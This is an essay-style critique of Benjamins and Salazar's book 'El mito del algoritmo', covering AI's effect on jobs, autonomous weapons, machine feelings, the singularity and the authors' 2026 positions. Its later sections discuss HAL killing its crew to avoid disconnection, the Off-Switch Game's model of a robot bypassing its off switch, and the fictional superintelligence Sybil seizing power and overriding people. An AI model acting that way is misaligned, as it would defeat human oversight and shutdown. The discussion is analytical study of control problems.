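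Employers give a more positive account. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 American executives and senior recruiters. Of the employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they had reduced it. But these are percentages of employers, not jobs, so one large company that stops recruiting graduates can more than offset the extra hires at many small ones.

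Overall employment figures in Spain support Benjamins and Salazar. Diario Sabemos' *La IA no destruye empleo en España por ahora* (2026) reports on a study by BBVA Research and Fedea, two economic research centres. The study found that more than 30% of Spanish workers are in occupations highly exposed to AI, and that employment in those occupations has grown faster than average since 2022. The Bank of Spain found that AI had not changed employment at 89% of companies, according to Qué!'s *IA y empleo en España* (2026).

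Programmers, particularly beginners, have fared worse. Job offers for junior programmers have fallen by about a third, according to Qué!'s *IA y empleo España* (2026), which reports on the BBVA and Fedea study. Doménech (2026), in *IA y empleo, ¿señales tempranas de ajuste?*, found that programming and IT consultancy had lost 23,400 workers in a year and telecommunications 11,800, even as total employment grew. The exposed occupations are so varied that growth in most of them can hide a sharp fall in one.

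Forecasts for Spain are gloomier than the current figures. *Inteligencia artificial y mercado de trabajo en España* (2026), a study from the research foundation Funcas, estimates that AI will eliminate between 1.7 and 2.3 million jobs over ten years, or about 8% to 10% of the jobs that existed at the end of 2025. In its projections, new occupations and the gains to remaining workers make up for only part of the loss. The estimate is based on how exposed each occupation is to AI, which is only a rough guide to what employers will do. Even if Salazar is right about new tasks, the total number of jobs could still fall.

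### Whether augmentation will last

The best argument that AI will augment workers rather than replace them is that demand can grow when production gets cheaper. When AP could produce earnings reports cheaply, it published twelve times as many and kept its reporters. Matt Sigelman, the president of the Burning Glass Institute, agrees with Benjamins and Salazar that AI automates tasks, not jobs. He says in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the effect on workers depends on whether they get more valuable tasks, whether greater efficiency creates new demand, and whether employers keep the savings.

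Unreliable AI also leaves plenty for people to do. Suppose a design studio has ten projects that would each take a designer 11.5 hours, or 115 hours in all. It tries an AI that does acceptable work four times out of ten. Nobody knows in advance which four results will be acceptable, so a designer spends an hour checking each one and then redoes the six failures from scratch, which takes 79 hours in total. The studio still needs its designers, and if lower prices bring in 46% more projects, it will need as many hours of their work as before.

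By the same calculation, augmentation could be temporary. If the AI succeeds nine times out of ten, the ten projects take only 21.5 hours of human work, nearly half of it checking. The studio would then need more than five times as many projects to keep its designers fully employed. Some markets might grow that much, as AP's did, but a town's demand for restaurant logos is limited. If AI learns to check its own work reliably, designers will no longer be needed for the checking either.

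This time, new kinds of work may not make up for the jobs lost to machines. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. An AI that could do all of today's remote work would probably have general skills like a person's, so it could learn many of the new jobs as they appeared. This is the strongest objection to Salazar's comparison with earlier industrial revolutions, whose machines were more like the calculator.

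Over the next decade, though, moving people between jobs may be a more immediate problem. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report from Bughin's former institute, estimate that the US could create more jobs than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers may have to leave declining occupations, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. An office clerk, for example, may lack the certificates needed for new jobs in healthcare and construction.

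Beginners also have less reason for confidence than experienced workers. In *El impacto de la IA generativa en el trabajo y la educación*, Cabrales (2026) writes that generative AI is reorganising tasks more than it is eliminating jobs, but that it favours senior workers and may make it harder for juniors to enter the job market. In *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, Greathouse (2026) argues that people develop judgement through junior work, so companies that automate it without replacing the training it provides may run short of future managers. Salazar's plan for people to share the complex decisions depends on enough people having learned to make them.

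## Machine autonomy, feelings and the fear of losing control

The most serious fear in *El mito del algoritmo* is that machines will one day rule people. In chapter 1, Benjamins and Salazar answer Hawking's warning by calling machine rule a myth that is not necessarily false or impossible, but is not true and plausible either.

That sentence is ambiguous. In Spanish, "need not" (*no tiene por qué*) can also apply to the second half, in which case Salazar and Benjamins are saying only that the myth may or may not come true, as with most predictions. If "need not" applies only to the first half, they are saying that machine rule is possible but implausible, and they need to show why the chance is low. Even if it is low, the fear could be well founded. Most people would call a 1% chance implausible, but a 1% chance of permanently losing control of the world would justify a great deal of worry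 and expense.

On the back cover, "unfounded fears" (*miedos infundados*) may refer just to those fears that turn out to have no basis, which would fit chapter 1. But the publisher also writes there that Musk and Hawking have fed an apocalyptic vision of the future, so readers will probably count their warnings among the fears to dismantle. Salazar and Benjamins take the warnings more seriously. They write that many renowned scientists warn of AI's "real danger", and ask whether people will come to trust machines so much that they hand over every part of their daily routine. People could lose control that way even if the machines never revolted.

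Chapter 3 is about whether machines should make lethal or final decisions, chapter 7 is about whether they can feel, and chapter 8 is about whether they could escape human control. The answers are largely independent, since a missile can pick a target without feeling anything and a machine with feelings could still be under human control.

### Killer robots and the red button

Chapter 3, "War of the machines", has about ten pages on "Killer robots", followed by "I can, but should I?" and "The red button, in the hands of a machine?" The red button gets only about a page before the book moves on to cyberwar. The last two headings are questions, and Salazar gave her own answer in her article for Fundación Pablo VI. She wrote that what matters is whether people should let algorithms make important decisions by themselves, not whether algorithms will be able to. AI may draw better conclusions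 from data than a person can, she argued, but for the moment it can't put a decision in context or supply the ethics. She saw AI as simply a technology that improves people's lives, as the printing press and the washing machine did.

Salazar is right to ask whether weapons should choose their own targets before asking whether they can, because some have long been able to. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, searches an area for enemy radars and dives onto them without a person approving the target.

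Her point about context is also good. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to start with only five missiles. He was right, since sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. A machine that relied only on the sensors would have passed on the warning as real.

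Keeping a person involved can mean that they approve every strike, or only that they watch and can stop one. An operator who has five seconds to object, and has already seen the system get 500 targets right, will rarely object, so in practice the system makes the final decision.

The comparison with the washing machine also leaves out competition. A household has no rival to worry about when it does laundry, but an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Several governments therefore face the question "Should we let them?" at once, and each has a reason to say yes if it expects the others to, so a careful engineer in one country can't settle it.

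### Sophia and machine feelings

Chapter 7, "My girlfriend/boyfriend is a robot", discusses Sophia, a talking robot with a lifelike face from the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Benjamins and Salazar attribute its fame largely to its ability to show more than 60 kinds of feeling while talking to interviewers. They suggest that this, along with the "irrationality and exoticism" around such technology, is perhaps why Saudi Arabia made it a citizen. They remark that it even had more rights than Saudi women. They also report critics' objection that citizenship is more than a signed paper, since it requires an identity and at least fingerprints, and brings rights, such as marrying and voting, and duties, such as paying tax. They ask whether Sophia will ever pay tax.

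The mockery is fair, and the citizenship reveals more about a government's taste for publicity than about the robot. But the comparison with Saudi women takes the grant too seriously, because a machine that can't want to marry or vote gains nothing from the right to do so. Salazar and Benjamins are also less sceptical about the technology. They rely on a description by Sophia's creator, David Hanson, who had a product to promote. He says the robot recognises faces, keeps eye contact, learns from its conversations and understands human language, though understanding language is a much bigger claim than recognising a face.

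Salazar and Benjamins then promise to examine whether such fears have a basis, under the heading "Could a robot be capable of love?" Salazar used nearly the same title for an article in Bifurcaciones' 2023 magazine issue *Inteligencia artificial*. In it, she reused part of the Sophia passage and described Akihiko Kondo, a Japanese man who spent more than €17,000 on a wedding to Hatsune Miku, a virtual singer who appears as a hologram. The company behind Miku issued a certificate that the two had married "beyond dimensions".

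Salazar concluded that AI has no feelings or emotions today, although people can increasingly simulate them, and that it is hard to predict whether it ever will have them. This position is sensible because there is no agreed test for an inner life, and the evidence supports little more than a claim about the present. The sixty facial expressions show that engineers can copy the outward signs of feeling, and Kondo's wedding shows that these signs are enough for some people, but neither is evidence of an inner life.

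Salazar added that people will need rules for living with AI whether or not it ever feels anything. Safety doesn't depend on whether a machine has feelings either, because it can be dangerous without them.

### HAL 9000 and harm without malice

Chapter 8, "The day the technological singularity arrived", opens with a two-page section called "Hal 9000 takes control". HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of the crew after learning that two astronauts may disconnect it. Many viewers remember HAL's fear of dying, but HAL also says that the mission is too important for people to endanger, a reason that would apply equally to a machine with no feelings.

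The main objection to judging AI's danger by whether it could become conscious or hostile is that a system pursuing a goal may resist interruption simply because interruption gets in the way. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this problem with a mathematical model of a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the person a chance to stop it.

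Suppose the robot's score is whatever the action is worth to the person, and being switched off scores 0. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10 points, acting at once scores 10. Waiting for the person to decide scores only 9 on average if the person wrongly switches the robot off one time in ten. A robot designed to get the highest score will therefore act without waiting.

Now suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of gaining 10 points and a 40% chance of losing 10. Acting at once scores 2 on average (6 − 4). Waiting for the decision of a person who never makes mistakes scores 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. Even if the person gets one decision in ten wrong, waiting scores 5 (5.4 − 0.4). The robot still goes for the highest score, so it leaves the off switch alone.

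Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should make machines suitably uncertain about what people want. The robot in their model is far simpler than a real AI system. Developers train real systems on examples and rewards, and can't set their uncertainty directly. But the model shows that a machine can come into conflict with people over its off switch without being conscious or malicious.

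Benjamins and Salazar's best reply is that people choose what AI to build and what to hand over to it. Benjamins made this case in the same issue of Bifurcaciones, where he called for "a little Dutch sobriety". He was responding to an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful models, and to a statement by Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and others that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. Benjamins granted that nobody could say with scientific certainty whether a disaster was coming, but he argued that AI has no intentions or consciousness, so the consequences depend on the people and organisations that use it.

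*The Off-Switch Game* partly supports him, because in the paper, designers decide which kind of robot to build. The next heading in chapter 8, "Controlled autonomy", also suggests machines that act by themselves within limits that people set.

However, Benjamins' own example shows that an AI system can cause harm in pursuing a goal without being conscious or hostile. He writes that big companies exist to make money and instruct their AI systems accordingly, which is lawful but can have harmful side effects. The company is responsible for the harm, as Benjamins says, but knowing whom to blame doesn't make an accident less likely. He proposes that companies ask about possible harm before they use a system. That works for harms they can foresee, but much less well if the system finds a way to its goal that nobody thought of.

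Benjamins also relied on a description of AI that is now outdated. He explained that ChatGPT had learned to predict missing words by training on enormous amounts of text, so it could seem to reason and grasp cause and effect but couldn't actually do either. Some people thought such abilities could emerge in very large models. He disagreed, but called his view "one more opinion". By late 2026, AI agents could complete a large share of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which is hard to reconcile with an inability to reason.

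The fear had also changed. In EFE's *La inteligencia artificial "se nos va de las manos"* (2026), Alicia Ortiz de Zárate, a researcher at the Autonomous University of Madrid, explains that the extinction debate is about agentic AI, which acts with more autonomy and less human supervision than programs that only produce content. The argument that a chatbot merely predicts words does not address the fear of a system that acts.

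Some specialists still side with Benjamins. In Agencia SINC's *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades*, three Spanish AI experts call talk of superintelligence and extinction a smokescreen for immediate problems, and they want developers to bear direct legal liability. But they want people to describe recent hacks by language models as "cybercrimes". Liability would give companies a stronger reason to prevent such hacks, which would also help with the long-term worry. The hacks themselves give little reason to relax about machines that act without supervision.

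### The singularity and the pace of AI research

Hawking's argument depends on AI improving AI, each time faster than the last. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 months and so on, which stays below 24 months however many generations there are. This is the simplest mathematical form of the singularity. If AI instead doubles the pace of research only once, every generation takes six months, so progress is fast but steady. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could slow down.

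In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, looked for signs of such an acceleration. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

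Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up from AI, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But the following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

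Both reports can be right, since they describe different companies and measures. Writing code is also only part of research. If it takes up 30% of a project and AI does it instantly, the project still takes 70% as long as before. Researchers need AI to help with the rest, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results, before the overall pace can double.

METR's estimate is serious evidence for the first half of Hawking's argument, that AI can speed up its own development. It provides little evidence about the second half, because a pace that has doubled once fits both the steady version and the early stages of the runaway one. Only further measurements can tell them apart. AI also does not yet redesign itself alone, as Hawking imagined it would. People still set the goals, pay for the computers and, at Google DeepMind at least, guide most of the changes.

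A faster pace makes control harder even without a singularity. If new models arrive in half the time, testers have half as long to find each one's faults. In 2020, Benjamins and Salazar could reasonably treat self-improvement as a distant prospect from films. By the end of 2026, companies were measuring it, so the judgement "not plausible" would need a much better defence.

### Sybil

The epilogue takes place on Earth in the last years of the 21st century. Sybil, a superintelligence that has gained supremacy over people and all other AI, keeps repeating that it exists and is aware of its existence. It complains that "ridiculous" humans can't see that it is doing what is best for them by saving them from the extinction they were heading for. Sybil remembers once trying to become human to understand how people reason and make decisions. It failed, for the first time ever, and the feeling still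 runs through its circuits, so it goes back over its data, hoping to finally make sense of human logic.

It is strange for a book against unfounded fears to end with a story about a world ruled by uncontrolled technology. Benjamins and Salazar give some reasons in their introduction to the story, where they write that nobody knows what will happen with AI and that it depends on what people do now. They add that dystopian scenes from science fiction tend to filter into the real world, and that imagination will continue to provide a "guide". They then invite readers into the story's world and ask whether the humans are the ones out of control.

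So Salazar and Benjamins mean the story at least partly as a warning, which fits the hedged sentence in chapter 1 much better than the back cover. But in chapter 1 they blamed science fiction for feeding the myth of machine rule, and here they write more of it. The glossary comes straight after the story, so this tale (cuento) never gets a factual account (cuenta).

Sybil is a better warning than a robot army would have been, because it isn't hostile. It has taken power to ensure human survival, an aim nearly everyone shares, and it overrides people's objections to achieve it. This is close to the problem in *The Off-Switch Game*, where a robot that is certain of its goal has no reason to defer to anyone. However, Sybil begins by declaring itself conscious, and it is full of contempt and frustration. A reader could easily conclude that the danger starts when a machine becomes conscious, and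 so overlook a system that makes the same decisions without self-awareness.

### Salazar's position in 2026

By September 2026, the claim that AI was escaping human control had become "the mantra of recent days" in Spain, according to EFE. Salazar disagreed. The headline of Casado (2026), *Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA): La humanidad desaparecerá, pero si no aprovecha la IA*, gives her view that humanity will disappear only if it fails to use AI. According to the milder summary, the world can't deal with global problems such as climate change and health crises without the best technology.

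The milder claim is reasonable. The headline may be stronger than what Salazar meant, but taken literally it replaces one prediction of extinction with another that needs just as much proof. Climate change and pandemics can do enormous harm without ending the species. Even if AI turns out to be essential against them, it could still be dangerous, just as a drug can be both necessary and toxic.

Two weeks later, Salazar's organisation launched OdiseIA4Human, an international movement to turn AI from a threat into an ally. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people want. In its press release, OdiseIA (2026) calls for "human–human alignment" first, meaning that people must agree on which values to protect, what limits to set and what future to build before they ask technology to align with their values. Salazar adds that society has talked for years, "with good reason",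 about AI's risks and now needs to go a step further.

This is partly right, because a perfectly obedient AI would be no comfort if its owners wanted something terrible, and governments can't ban machines from launching missiles until they agree to. But even if everyone agreed that a machine should stop when told to, developers would still have to build one that does. Waiting for agreement is also risky, because people have never agreed on their values and AI companies are not holding back until they do. It makes more sense to work on the agreement and the engineering at the same time.

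The movement's plans are mostly about employment. OdiseIA will publish a report on AI and work from 2027 to 2030, run a competition to invent future professions, hold a summit on 23 February 2027 and build an international community. The press release mentions human supervision, but none of these projects is specifically about keeping control of autonomous systems. It also opens by saying that using AI "is no longer an option", which leaves only the question of how to live with it. In her article for Fundación Pablo VI, Salazar had wanted people to ask whether they should let machines decide important matters at all. People can accept AI in general and still refuse to use it for a particular job, but a campaign against "paralysing fear" makes that harder to remember.

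Salazar still warns people about AI, though. In *Idoia Salazar, directora del Observatorio de la IA*, an interview from 4 December, Baena (2026) quotes her in the headline as saying that no AI loves you and that it "only calculates you". According to the summary, models can simulate empathy and affection, but people shouldn't mistake the responses for emotions. This is good advice for someone who confides in a chatbot every night, since the program can produce loving words whether or not it feels love. But her claim is weaker as a theory of minds than what she wrote in 2023, because "only calculates" assumes that calculation could never amount to feeling.
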